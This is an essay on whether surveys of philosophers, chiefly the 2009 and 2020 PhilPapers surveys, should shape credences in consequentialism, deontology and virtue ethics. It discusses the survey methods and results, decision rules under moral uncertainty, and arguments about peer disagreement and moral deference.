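# Surveys of professional philosophers as evidence for credences in moral theories

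## Credences in moral theories and why they need a source

The three main families of moral theory are consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and philosophers have never agreed on which is right. The PhilPapers surveys of 2009 and 2020, which asked professional philosophers for their positions on a long list of questions, found support divided among all three, with no majority for any. If philosophers divide about evenly among the three, should you be about equally confident in each?

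A credence is a degree of belief between 0, certainty that a claim is false, and 1, certainty that it is true. Somebody with a credence of 0.8 in consequentialism thinks it very probably correct and has a credence of 0.2 that it is not. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory or claim is right, as distinct from uncertainty about the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice may know all the facts about the nets and still not know whether she has to give the money, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

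The three theories can imply different answers about what you should do, even in a small case. Suppose you have promised to help a friend move house this morning. On the way, you meet a stranger whose car has broken down and who will miss a job interview unless you drive her there. You can't reach your friend, and nobody else is around to help.

Consequentialism is the family of views on which the rightness of acts depends only on how good the outcomes are. On this view, you should drive the stranger if the benefit of the job outweighs, even slightly, your friend's lost morning and some lost trust. Deontology is the family of views on which some duties or rights hold even when breaching them would bring better outcomes. Your promise gave your friend a claim on you, and a somewhat larger benefit to somebody else doesn't cancel it, though a deontologist can still let you break the promise when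 the stakes are higher, such as to save a life. Virtue ethics takes good character, and what a person of good character would do, as basic. Such a person is both loyal and kind, so the answer probably depends on details like how badly your friend is counting on you.

### What the number means

Assigning a probability to a moral theory may seem odd. Whether consequentialism is true is not a matter of chance, and if it is true, it is presumably necessarily true, as arithmetic is. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli counts the assignment of probabilities between 0 and 1 to moral claims among the most serious worries for anyone who wants to treat moral uncertainty like ordinary factual uncertainty.

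MacAskill and colleagues reply with a case from mathematics. It is a necessary truth either that the thousandth digit of π is a 7 or that it isn't. But if you haven't worked it out, you should have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7, and you should pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. So it can be sensible to have a credence between 0 and 1 in a necessary truth. The reply seems right as far as it goes. But the 0.1 has an obvious source, because there are ten digits and in the long run each turns up equally often. Credences in moral theories have no such source. You could count three theories and give each a third, but somebody who divides consequentialism into two versions will count four and give consequentialism half.

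Most writers on the subject also assume that moral credences behave like probabilities, so that your credences in a full set of rival theories add up to 1. According to *Moral Bayesianism*, a paper about this assumption, almost all discussions make it without saying so. This assumption helps explain the appeal of surveys, since a table of percentages already looks like a set of credences.

### How the numbers change what to do

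The leading proposal for acting under moral uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a given theory is the strength of the reasons that theory gives for choosing it. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average of those values across theories, weighted by your credence in each.

Go back to the promise. Let A be driving the stranger and B be keeping your word, and set virtue ethics aside for a moment. Stipulate a common scale on which consequentialism ranks A above B by 4 units and deontology ranks B above A by 10. If your credence in consequentialism is *c*, and the rest goes to deontology, A comes out ahead only when

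4*c* > 10(1 − *c*), which means *c* > 10/14, or about 0.71.

If you split your credence evenly between consequentialism and deontology, A's weighted advantage is 2 and B's is 5, so you should keep the promise. If your credence in consequentialism is 0.8, A's advantage is 3.2 and B's is 2, so you should drive the stranger. At 0.6, you think consequentialism is more likely true than not, but you should still keep the promise because more is at stake if deontology is right. If you add virtue ethics back in and it ranks A and B equally, it adds nothing to either side. A then wins only if your credence in consequentialism is more than two and a half times your credence in deontology, so with a credence of one third in each theory, you should choose B.

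Philosophers dispute whether moral theories can be compared on a common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that it is unclear what could make four extra deaths on a utilitarian view weigh more or less than one forbidden killing on a deontological view.

Rules that do without a common scale still need credences. The simplest, which Gustafsson notes is disparagingly called "My Favourite Theory", is to follow whichever theory you have most credence in. It ignores the stakes, so the person at 0.6 breaks the promise. Its advice also depends on how you divide up the theories. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism (the best-known form of consequentialism, on which you should maximise total wellbeing) and 0.4 in a non-consequentialist view. She then learns that her utilitarianism was two slightly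 different theories, each at 0.3. Her favourite theory is now the non-consequentialist one, so the rule's advice changes, even though both versions of utilitarianism still recommend what they did before. Expected choiceworthiness doesn't have this problem, since two theories at 0.3 that agree about a choice, and about how much is at stake in it, count as much as one at 0.6. But it is a problem for anyone who applies My Favourite Theory to survey figures, because the people who write the questionnaire decide how finely the theories are divided.

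In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant describe splitting charitable donations so that each charity's share matches your credence in the theories that recommend it. They report that philanthropists already use something like this approach to distribute billions of dollars. Proportional giving has no threshold, so a shift in credence from 0.5 to 0.6 moves a tenth of the budget, whereas under expected choiceworthiness the same shift might change nothing if the threshold is at 0.71.

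MacAskill and colleagues also work through a case about giving that doesn't need the three big theories. Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries who fail to give much of their income to the very poor do something as wrong as walking past a drowning child. MacAskill and colleagues assume that saving a child's life costs about $3,200. They estimate that if Singer is right, the case for giving is at least ten times, and perhaps less than a hundred times, as strong as the case for keeping the money would be if he is wrong. They conclude that you should give if your credence in Singer's conclusion is 0.1 or more, and that you may keep the money if it is below 0.01. The argument is very rough, as they acknowledge. Still, many people who have heard Singer's argument and weren't persuaded probably couldn't say whether their credence is 0.2 or 0.005.

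### Where the literature gets its credences

All of these rules need someone to supply the credences, but the literature on moral uncertainty mostly takes them as given. Lockhart's (2000) *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* adapted decision theory to moral choice and drew sustained attention to the problem. Weatherson's (2002) review, *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences, by Ted Lockhart*, sets out the book's main principle: do whatever you are most confident is morally permissible. Where rightness comes in degrees, Lockhart would have you maximise expected rightness instead. For people who lack perfect access to the relevant subjective probabilities, he recommends the action that most probably maximises expected rightness. This helps someone who can't quite tell what her credences are, but not someone who knows them and wonders whether they are any good.

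Weatherson doubts that these credences should guide action at all. He imagines Jane, who is taking the subway to visit a sick friend in hospital. Another rider convinces her that morality demands impartial concern for everyone, so she ought to visit whichever patient most needs a visitor. She visits her friend anyway, feeling a little guilty. If her new belief was false, Weatherson can find nothing to criticise, because she did the right thing out of care for her friend. On this view, what you ought to do depends on the true moral principles and your beliefs about the facts, not on your credences in moral theories.

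The obvious reply, also given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the true principles are hard to find out, and people have to decide somehow in the meantime. Jane's case is also persuasive partly because her new belief had so little support. If one conversation on a train convinced you of a theory, the sensible objection is that your credence in it is too high given its source. Even if Weatherson is right about action, you can still ask how confident to be in consequentialism simply because you want to know whether it is true.

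MacAskill and colleagues openly leave aside the question of what credences you ought to have in moral theories, beyond arguing briefly that everyone should be at least moderately unsure on contentious moral matters. They also say little about how much disagreement should change your moral beliefs, and they stay neutral on whether their rules should use the credences you actually have or the ones you ought to have. They say that moral uncertainty supports no firm conclusion about abortion or vegetarianism until somebody has done "the difficult job of figuring out" what the credences are or should be. At the end of the book, they list a reasonable distribution of credence across theories among the topics they didn't get to cover.

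A rule for acting on credences in moral theories can be correct whatever those credences are, so it is reasonable to study the rule without saying where the credences come from. But anyone who wants to apply the rule needs credences, and the PhilPapers surveys are a readily available source of numbers.

### Three uses for a survey

You could use a survey's figures directly as your credences. If a third of philosophers favour deontology, your credence in deontology becomes a third, whatever you thought before. This is pure deference, because you adopt a credence based on what others believe without judging their reasons. That credence may not match any respondent's, since a profession split three ways could consist entirely of people who are sure of their own theory.

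A survey can also serve as one piece of evidence among others. You start with your own credence and adjust it according to how reliable you think philosophers are. MacAskill and colleagues give a worked example, though they use it to estimate the value of moral research and don't discuss surveys. The head of a foundation is choosing between a malaria charity and a campaign for cage-free hens. Her credence that conditions on factory farms matter morally is 0.01, and she assumes that the majority opinion among philosophers is right on moral issues 90% of the time. The probability that the conditions matter and most philosophers say so is 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.009. The probability that they don't matter but most philosophers say they do is 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.099. If she finds that most philosophers say the conditions matter, her new credence should be 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8.3%.

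That is a large jump from 1%, but far below the 90% she would reach if she took the philosophers' reliability as her own confidence. It is enough to redirect her $10 million, because on the example's figures the money should go to the hens at any credence above roughly 2.6%. If the philosophers were 75% reliable, she would reach 2.9%, which is barely enough. At 70% she would reach 2.3%, and asking them would not change her decision. The result therefore depends heavily on the 90% figure, which is only an assumption, and MacAskill and colleagues admit that the reliability of moral philosophy is hard to assess. The example also assumes that philosophers lean one way or the other, but they don't on the choice among the three theories.

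The remaining use of these surveys is as a warning against overconfidence, which is the use MacAskill and colleagues come closest to endorsing. They write that equally intelligent, well-read and reflective people disagree on many moral questions, so you should allow a reasonable chance that the others are right. They compare this to two people who add up a restaurant bill in their heads and get different totals. Each should suspect a mistake, which they wouldn't need to do if both had checked the sum carefully several times. They also cite evidence from psychology that people who say they are 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time, and that most experts do no better than anyone else. Moral beliefs can't be checked this way, but it would be strange if ethics were the one subject where people got their confidence right. For this purpose, a survey only needs to show that a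 good number of competent people disagree with you, and it doesn't matter much whether the split is 30/30/40 or 20/35/45.

These uses can lead the same person to act differently. Suppose the consequentialist from the earlier example, whose credence is 0.8, learns that equal numbers of philosophers favour consequentialism and deontology. If she copies the figures, she gives the two theories equal credence and keeps her promise. If she treats the survey as evidence, she has to ask how likely that result would be on each theory. If she thinks philosophers would have split evenly whichever theory were true, the result favours neither, so her credence stays at 0.8 and she drives the stranger to the interview. If she takes the survey as a warning, she should lower her credence, but the fact that philosophers disagree doesn't determine by how much. The threshold for driving the stranger is 0.71,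 so she still does it at 0.75 but not at 0.65.

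## What the PhilPapers surveys asked and what philosophers answered

Any use of a survey depends on knowing who answered it and what answers they could give. PhilPapers is an online index of philosophical writing, and the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran both of its surveys. The surveys covered the whole of philosophy, from free will to the nature of time, so the choice among moral theories was one of many questions.

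### The 2009 survey

*What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2013) describes the first survey, which ran in November 2009. Bourget and Chalmers could not get contact details for every professional philosopher, so they picked 99 leading departments and wrote to all 1,972 regular faculty members. Eighty-nine of these departments were in English-speaking countries, granted PhDs and scored at least 1.9 in the Philosophical Gourmet Report, a ranking of philosophy departments. The other ten, seven of them in continental Europe, were added for their strength in analytic philosophy, the tradition that dominates English-speaking universities. Of those contacted, 931 (47%) completed the survey. More than 2,000 other people also took it online, where it was open to anyone, but the 2009 figures below are for the 931.

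Each respondent got thirty questions in random order. The one on moral theory was "Normative ethics: deontology, consequentialism, or virtue ethics?", with no definitions. Bourget and Chalmers knew that many of their labels were ambiguous, but they thought longer descriptions would introduce new ambiguities and that people would report the results by the short labels anyway.

Respondents could "accept" or "lean toward" one of the three theories. If neither answer fitted, they could accept more than one theory, reject all three, or choose an intermediate view or some other alternative. They could also skip the question, or answer that it was too unclear, that there was no fact of the matter, that they were undecided, or that they didn't know the issue well enough.

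Deontology got 25.9%, consequentialism 23.6% and virtue ethics 18.2%. The remaining 32.3%, more than chose any one theory, gave some other answer. The gap between deontology and consequentialism is about twenty people.

The most common answer in that last group was to accept more than one theory (8.4% of all respondents). Others were undecided (5.2%), held an intermediate view (4.0%), chose another alternative (3.5%), said they did not know the issue well enough (3.3%) or rejected all three theories (2.7%). Every other answer, including that there is no fact of the matter, got less than 2%.

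An easy way to turn the survey results into credences is to drop this third of respondents and rescale the rest, which gives deontology 38%, consequentialism 35% and virtue ethics 27%. But about 6% of respondents rejected all three theories or preferred an alternative, and dropping them leaves no credence for the possibility that the right theory isn't on the list.

In 2009, only about a quarter of respondents accepted one of the three moral theories outright (9.9% deontology, 9.7% consequentialism and 5.6% virtue ethics), while 43% leaned towards one. On the existence of God, by contrast, 62% accepted atheism and only 11% leaned towards it. Most philosophers were therefore not sure of their own view on moral theory. It is harder to say how unsure they were, because "lean toward" could cover a credence of 0.9 in a theory or one of 0.4 in the theory they found least implausible.

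### The 2020 survey

The second survey ran in October and November 2020. Bourget and Chalmers report in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* that 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world took part, and that the number of questions rose from 30 to 100. Forty of the questions, including the one on moral theory, went to all participants. PhilPapers describes this as its most recent survey of philosophers, so the latest figures are six years old.

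The 2020 survey went to a much broader group than the 2009 survey. In Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US, the group included all regular faculty at departments that grant a bachelor's degree in philosophy and have at least four members. Elsewhere, it included philosophers at similar departments who had published in English. Of the 7,685 people invited, 23% completed the survey, about half the 2009 response rate.

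Bourget and Chalmers also changed how people could answer. In 2009, a respondent who favoured both deontology and virtue ethics could only tick "accept more than one", without naming them. In 2020, respondents could accept, reject or lean either way on each theory separately, so the answers can be counted in two ways. A theory's inclusive share is the percentage of respondents who accept or lean towards it, including those who also chose another. Its exclusive share is the percentage who accept or lean towards only that theory.

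In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, the inclusive shares are 37.0% for virtue ethics, 32.1% for deontology and 30.6% for consequentialism. The exclusive shares, in the same order, are 25.0%, 19.7% and 21.4%. The percentages are based on the 1,741 people who answered the question and leave out 44 who skipped it or didn't know the issue well enough.

The three inclusive shares look like a set of credences only because they happen to add up to 99.6%. About 18% of respondents endorsed none of the three theories and so add nothing to the total. Roughly 16%, or about 270 people, endorsed more than one and are counted two or three times, which nearly offsets the missing 18%. If more philosophers had combined theories, the total would have been well over 100%, as it is for the survey's question about the aim of philosophy (about 164%).

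The method of counting also changes the order. Deontology is ahead of consequentialism on inclusive shares, which count everyone who endorsed a theory, but behind it on exclusive shares, which count only those who endorsed neither of the other two. The order reverses because deontology's supporters were the most likely to endorse another theory as well. About 39% of them did, compared with 30% for consequentialism and 32% for virtue ethics. So it is unclear whether deontology or consequentialism has more support.

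Even the inclusive figures probably understate how many philosophers mix theories, because some respondents chose "alternative view" and wrote in pluralism. This was the most common write-in answer, with 31 respondents. A pluralist in ethics thinks there are several basic moral considerations and that no single one explains the rest, which is close to what someone might mean by selecting two of the options. Another 23 respondents wrote in particularism, roughly the view that no general principles settle what is right from case to case.

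### Whether opinion changed

Virtue ethics received 18.2% in 2009 and 37.0% in 2020, but PhilPapers warns against comparing the main results of the two surveys because they cover different groups of people and count the answers differently.

To compare the 2020 results more fairly with those from 2009, Bourget and Chalmers selected 100 departments by much the same ranking criteria as in 2009. Of the 2,407 philosophers they had invited from these departments, 648 completed the survey. They counted under each theory only the people who chose it alone, and put everyone else, including those who skipped the question, under "other". They also separately compared the answers of people from the 2009 target group who responded both times.

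| Percentage choosing | Deontology | Consequentialism | Virtue ethics | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, 99 departments, one theory only | 25.9 | 23.6 | 18.2 | 32.3 |
| 2020, comparable departments, one theory only | 22.5 | 21.3 | 18.2 | 38.0 |
| 2020, all respondents, one theory only | 19.7 | 21.4 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| 2020, all respondents, several theories allowed | 32.1 | 30.6 | 37.0 | 18.2 |
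| Same people in 2009, one theory only | 22.8 | 29.4 | 16.0 | 31.8 |
| Same people in 2020, one theory only | 20.8 | 23.7 | 18.7 | 36.8 |

In comparable departments, virtue ethics had exactly the same share in both years. Of the apparent 19-point rise, about 7 points come from including the wider profession, where virtue ethics is more popular, and the other 12 come from counting people who also endorsed another theory.

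The shares for deontology and consequentialism fell slightly in comparable departments, but this is weak evidence of a change of opinion. If you treat the two sets of respondents as random samples, a difference of up to about four points could easily be chance, and neither theory lost that much. The new format made it easy to endorse several theories, which could also have caused some of the fall. Some people who would have picked one theory in 2009 probably picked two, which moved them from that theory's exclusive share into "other".

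To allow for this, Bourget and Chalmers use a measure they call swing, which PhilPapers explains on its page of comparisons. Swing is the change in a theory's share minus the average change across all the theories on offer. In comparable departments, the three theories lost 1.9 points on average, so virtue ethics, which lost nothing, has a swing of +1.9. Deontology has a swing of −1.5 and consequentialism about −0.5. If the new format took the same number of points from every theory, swing would remove its effect completely. But the format may well have taken more from deontology, since deontologists were the most likely to combine theories. In that case, some of the swing away from deontology results from the format.

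The people who answered both surveys moved further, by 4.0 points away from consequentialism and 4.4 points towards virtue ethics. Both swings were among the ten largest in that group across the thirty shared questions. This is the best evidence in the surveys that philosophers sometimes change their minds about moral theory. The net shifts are still only a few points in eleven years, although any individual moves in opposite directions would cancel out in the totals.

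In the table, deontology leads in the ranked departments in both years, virtue ethics leads among all respondents in 2020, and consequentialism leads among the people who answered twice. Someone who takes the most popular theory among philosophers as her favourite theory and acts on it will therefore follow a different theory depending on which row she uses. In the earlier case of the promise and the stranded stranger, she would keep her promise on the 2009 figures and break it on the figures for the people who answered twice. If she instead maximised expected choiceworthiness with the stakes given in that case, she would keep her promise on every row, because consequentialism's share is never close to two and a half times deontology's.

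### What specialists in ethics answered

Most of the respondents don't work on moral theory. In 2009, the most common specialism was metaphysics, and only 139 of the 931 respondents listed normative ethics, the study of what makes acts right or wrong. If you want to know what people who have studied the question think, you might prefer to look at the answers from those 139.

Bourget and Chalmers compare specialists with non-specialists after excluding "other" answers and rescaling the rest to 100%. On this measure, 50.1% of specialists chose deontology, against 36.1% of non-specialists, and 17.3% chose virtue ethics, against 28.7%. That leaves about 33% of specialists and 35% of non-specialists for consequentialism, so the groups differ mainly in how they divide between deontology and virtue ethics. Because the percentages exclude "other" answers, those who chose deontology were not quite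 a majority of all specialists. The numbers are small enough that one percentage point represents about one person.

The 2020 survey gave a similar result for deontology, which 48.7% of specialists and 37.2% of non-specialists endorsed. These figures again exclude "other" answers, but this time they include people who endorsed several theories. The differences for consequentialism and virtue ethics were not statistically significant. Specialists favored deontology more than non-specialists did in both surveys, but their lower support for virtue ethics is less certain.

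Deferring to philosophers is difficult because the profession as a whole and its ethicists give different answers. Virtue ethics is the most popular of the three theories in the full 2020 sample, but the 2009 specialists put it last by a wide margin. The specialists' answers arguably should count for more because they know the arguments best, but people who already believe in moral duties and rights may also be more likely to go into ethics. The most extreme case is the philosophy of religion, where 78% of specialists in 2020 were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Few people would attribute that whole gap to what the specialists learned from studying the field.

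Specialists in ancient Greek philosophy, where Aristotle's ethics of character is central, were also more likely than others to favour virtue ethics in both surveys. In 2020, philosophers of science leaned towards consequentialism and political philosophers towards deontology. These correlations are weak, at around 0.15 where 1 would be perfect, but they mean that the overall percentages depend partly on how many specialists of each kind a survey reaches. When Bourget and Chalmers reweighted the 2020 answers to match the profession's mix of specialisms and genders, virtue ethics rose by about two points and the other two theories fell by about one point or less.

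### What philosophers thought their colleagues believed

Alongside the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers ran a "metasurvey", in which they asked philosophers to guess what percentage of the target group would choose each answer. 216 members of that group took part. Participants badly underestimated how many people would give "other" answers, so Bourget and Chalmers again compare rescaled figures.

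On average, the guessers expected consequentialism to get 41.5%, but it got 34.9%. They expected 34.4% for deontology, which got 38.3%. So philosophers as a group thought consequentialism was the leading theory when deontology was. They picked the wrong leader on only three other questions out of the thirty. The typical individual guess missed by 12 points for consequentialism and 11 for deontology, which is more than the averages suggest because high and low guesses partly cancel.

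These guesses are not bad compared with the whole metasurvey, where the average error was about 15 points. Philosophers did worse on some other questions about ethics. For example, they expected 53% of their colleagues to be moral realists, who believe that some moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks, but the actual figure was 67%.

The errors matter most to people who already take their colleagues' opinions into account. A philosopher who raised her credence in consequentialism because it seemed to be the most common view around her was probably relying on a false impression. On average, philosophers in the metasurvey underestimated the popularity of their own views by 2.5 points and overestimated that of opposing views by 1.4.

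### Practical questions

Philosophers agree much more about some practical moral questions than about moral theory. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 82% of respondents favored the view that first-trimester abortion is permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75% favored the view that capital punishment is impermissible. Most of the people who answered these two questions had chosen to answer more than the required fifty, so they may not be representative. But the figures are nearly the same among those who were required to answer these two.

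This makes the survey easier to use as evidence on those questions. But philosophers were split on the question closest to the one facing the foundation head in the earlier example. Asked whether it is permissible to eat animals and animal products in ordinary circumstances, 48% thought both were permissible, while 45% favoured vegetarianism or veganism. Neither side has a majority, so she couldn't use this result in her calculation. However, she was asking about conditions on factory farms, and some of the 48% may well object to those.

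Bioethicists, who study moral problems in medicine and the life sciences, have been surveyed separately. For *Survey* (Pierson 2024), researchers tried to reach everyone who had presented at either of two recent annual conferences of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, or who had an affiliation with a US bioethics training programme. They contacted 1,713 people and 824 completed the survey, a response rate of 48%, almost the same as for PhilPapers in 2009.

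The questions were mostly practical, on matters such as abortion, medical aid in dying and how to allocate scarce resources. *Bioethicists Today* (2024) reports that respondents' normative commitments (their more general moral views) predicted their answers, and that bioethicists differ from the US public in important ways. If general moral views help to produce the practical answers, a field with a different mix of those views might have reached a different majority. So even where a profession mostly agrees about a practical question, you may still need to ask why its members hold the moral views they do.

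## The case for letting philosophers' views guide credences

The argument for letting a survey of philosophers set your credences has three steps:

1. People who have studied a question for a long time are more likely than others to be right about it, and the people who have studied moral theory longest are philosophers.
2. You have no independent reason to think that you are more reliable on moral theory than they are.
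3. So your credences in moral theories should move to match theirs.

Step 1 is partly an empirical claim about how well philosophers judge moral questions. The philosophical dispute is mostly about the inference from step 2 to step 3. You might grant that you are no better at judging moral questions than the philosophers who disagree with you and still wonder why you have to change your credences. After all, you have looked at the arguments, and they seem to you to favour consequentialism.

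### Disagreement between equals

The usual answer starts with a disagreement between two people. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) gives the example of friends splitting a restaurant bill. You work out in your head that each person owes $43, and one of your friends gets $45. The two of you have done this many times, and when you have disagreed, she has been right as often as you. Neither of you is more tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks it is clear that you should become less confident in $43, and he argues that you should give the two answers roughly equal credence.

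Someone is your epistemic peer on a question if you think that, when the two of you disagree about it, each of you is equally likely to be wrong. On the equal-weight view, you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) defends this view with a case about horse races. You and a friend watch a long series of races and judge who won each one. You think she is as good a judge as you are, and you never learn the official results. Suppose that whenever you disagreed, you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right about 70 times. If you treat the races as independent, you would put the chance that she had done at least as well as you at less than one in ten thousand. You would have become almost certain that you were the better judge without checking any results.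 Elga calls this absurd, which seems right. Any figure above 50% would lead to the same conclusion after enough disagreements.

Christensen and Elga both discuss a rival view, which they find in the work of Thomas Kelly, that whoever judged the evidence correctly can stick to her conclusion. Christensen replies by adding more diners to the restaurant bill example. If 17 experts at mental arithmetic all agreed on $45, you would be irrational to stay fully confident in $43, even if $43 were right. You know that you sometimes make mistakes, and that you usually don't notice them when you make them.

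You also can't argue that your friend must have slipped because she said $45 and the answer is $43. Christensen requires your reason for blaming her to be independent of the reasoning in dispute. You would have such a reason if she said that everybody owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. You could then keep your answer, because you have made a common-sense check that is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and she probably hasn't.

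Elga turns this into a general rule. When you disagree with someone, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been before working through the question, had you known that the two of you would disagree in these circumstances. The rule covers people who are more likely than you to be right, as well as peers. If you would have said beforehand that an adviser had an 80% chance of being right in a disagreement with you, you should be 80% confident that she is right when you do disagree.

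### From one peer to a profession

If one peer counts as much as you do, 99 peers should count 99 times as much. Elga considers the objection that you might then as well form your opinions by sending out a poll. He accepts that if 99 people you regard as peers have judged the question independently, your own view should count for very little. The mathematics behind this goes back to Condorcet. If 99 people each have a 60% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

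No moral theory has majority support among philosophers. If you give every respondent to the 2009 PhilPapers survey equal weight, your credence in each theory will be below 0.4, so you should think each one is probably wrong.

Kelly doubts that head counts like this should matter. He imagines two worlds with exactly the same arguments about Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle about rational choice. Experts are evenly divided in one world and all happen to favour the same answer in the other. Kelly thinks a student should be equally confident in both worlds, because the arguments are the same and she could always have imagined intelligent people disagreeing. Christensen replies that actual disagreement gives her evidence that possible disagreement doesn't. She already knew that people could misjudge the arguments, but in the divided world she learns that some of them have, and she may be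 one of them. This seems right, and it is why a survey can be evidence about moral theory even though it contains no moral arguments.

Elga himself raises a harder problem for using the surveys. In his example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They have also argued about whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights matter much in ethics. Ann thinks Beth got most of these questions wrong, so even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, Ann doesn't expect Beth to be right about it. She therefore doesn't count Beth as a peer on abortion and needn't give Beth's view equal weight.

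Elga uses this case to show that the equal-weight view doesn't force people to abandon every controversial opinion. But a convinced consequentialist could treat the deontologists in the survey the same way. If she thinks they are wrong about promises, rights and whether you may kill one person to save five, she has no reason to expect them to be right about moral theory. She would then listen mainly to other consequentialists. Elga accepts that in practice people will defer most to those who already share their views on related questions.

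Christensen's independence requirement is harder to avoid, and it seems more appropriate when the dispute is about a whole moral theory. The consequentialist's opinions about promises and rights largely follow from her consequentialism, so she can't use them as independent evidence that deontologists are unreliable. Elga replies to this sort of objection that if Ann sets aside all her related views, there is no longer any fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is, so the equal-weight view implies nothing about how much weight Beth's opinion should get. But then Ann has no independent reason to think she is more reliable than Beth, which is all that step 2 of the argument requires.

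Elga also allows that people who share most of their outlook but differ on a few questions may well be peers. Many philosophers who disagree about moral theory may fit this description, since large majorities of the profession agree about abortion and capital punishment. The case for following philosophers is strongest if you have never worked out a view about rights or promises, because then you can't dismiss them in the way that Ann dismisses Beth.

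### The strong version

Lewis (2017) takes this reasoning about as far as it can go in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for discussing how to do the most good). Lewis argues that on almost any question, your credence should come from those of your peers and of people who know more than you, and that your own conviction should "weigh no more heavily in the balance than that of one other epistemic peer".

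Lewis's main example is about a tree. Adam's credence that it is an oak is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4, and each has told the other everything they know. Oliver can't identify trees, but he knows that Adam and Beatrice are equally good at it. His best estimate is 0.6, and over thousands of trees he would do better by averaging their credences than by always siding with one of them. Lewis thinks Adam should move to 0.6 as well. If Adam then went back up a little because the leaves look so much like oak leaves to him, he would be counting the leaves twice, since they are why he said 0.8.

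Lewis thinks you should believe what experts agree on and put little confidence in any answer they disagree about, even if you have studied the question for months. He gives the example of an amateur who becomes convinced of one school of macroeconomics. An outsider who knows that economists are divided would hardly change his mind on hearing that one more amateur had picked a side, and Lewis thinks the amateur should give his own conclusion no more weight than the outsider does.

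Lewis expects people to object that philosophers are poor experts. He grants that the profession may not reward finding the truth as well as it should, but philosophers still benefit from making good arguments, so they may do better than an intelligent layperson who has read a lot. Even if you could show that philosophers were hopeless on some topic, he thinks you should look for other people who had thought carefully about it before relying on yourself.

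However, even Lewis adjusts the percentages. His credence that God exists is about 0.1, although most people and most philosophers of religion believe in God. He largely discounts ordinary believers because they didn't form their belief independently of one another, and philosophers of religion because religious people may be more likely to enter the field. He admits that such adjustments leave a lot of room for discretion and start to resemble judging the question for yourself. The same difficulty arises with moral theory, where someone who takes the advice to be modest must still decide whether to follow the whole profession or its ethicists.

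Lewis also wants people to distinguish the credence that their own reading of the arguments supports from the credence they reach after taking other people's opinions into account. Suppose Beatrice moves from 0.4 to 0.6 because of Adam and reports only the 0.6. Anyone who then averages the reported credences gives Adam's opinion one and a half times its proper weight. The PhilPapers question didn't distinguish the two, so some answers may already partly reflect colleagues' opinions.

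### When other people bear the risk

A mistaken moral belief can also lead you to wrong somebody. Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, argues for deference on the basis of this risk. As *Moral Deference* summarises the argument, you have a duty to minimise the risk of acting wrongly, at least when other things are equal, so you may be morally required to defer to somebody who is a better judge than you.

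Suppose you are right about hard moral questions 70% of the time and a friend is right 85% of the time. Over 100 such decisions, you will act wrongly about 30 times if you follow your own judgement and about 15 times if you follow hers. The people you would wrong in the extra 15 cases could fairly complain that you put them at risk because you preferred to think for yourself.

Christensen makes the same point with a medical example. A doctor who rarely makes mistakes has just worked out a patient's dose when she learns that somebody earlier gave her a drug that makes 99% of people get such calculations wrong. She obviously has to ask a colleague to check the dose, even if she is in the 1% who get it right, because she can't tell that she is.

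Many philosophers still feel that something is wrong with taking a moral belief on somebody else's word. Enoch agrees that it seems fishy and attributes this to the emotions that usually go with moral judgement. Roughly, we want people to be moved by cruelty itself, and somebody who avoids it only because an expert called it wrong may not be.

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) points out that people often take moral advice. In one example, Tom and Sara are planning their wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask his parents, who are richer, to pay more than hers. They worry that they are biased because they would benefit if the answer were yes, so they ask a friend. Sliwa sees nothing wrong with this and compares it to a doctor asking a colleague to look at an X-ray because the patient is a friend. Some people are also better than others at telling bullying from teasing,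 say, because they have had more practice, just as experienced doctors are better at reading X-rays.

But Sliwa doesn't think you should settle controversial questions this way. Thoughtful people disagree about whether eating meat is wrong, so if you ask one friend and believe her, your belief depends on which friend you happened to ask. She adds that if you believed consequentialism because somebody told you it was true, your belief wouldn't be justified. She compares this to owning a painting that some distinguished experts attribute to Monet and others call a fake. You can't find out whether it is genuine by picking one expert and believing him.

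A survey avoids part of this problem because it gives you the opinions of many experts. If you learn that half of them think your supposed Monet is a fake, you shouldn't tell a buyer that it's certainly genuine, even though you still don't know whether it is. So Sliwa's argument is compatible with becoming less sure of your own moral theory, though it gives you no reason to adopt whichever one is most popular among philosophers.

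Enoch's argument is also harder to apply when philosophers are divided, because there is no single piece of advice to follow. At most, the split suggests how likely each option is to be morally wrong, and you still have to consider how serious each wrong would be.

### The weaker version

You can reject all of this as a way to set your credences and still think that the surveys count against being 95% sure of any one theory. In 2009, a quarter of respondents accepted one of the three theories outright, and the largest group of them, 39%, chose deontology. If at most one of the theories is true, then at most 39% of these philosophers accepted the true one, so most of them were wrong. If you are 95% sure of consequentialism, you need a reason to think that you have done much better than they did. Feeling sure isn't such a reason, because many of them presumably felt sure too.

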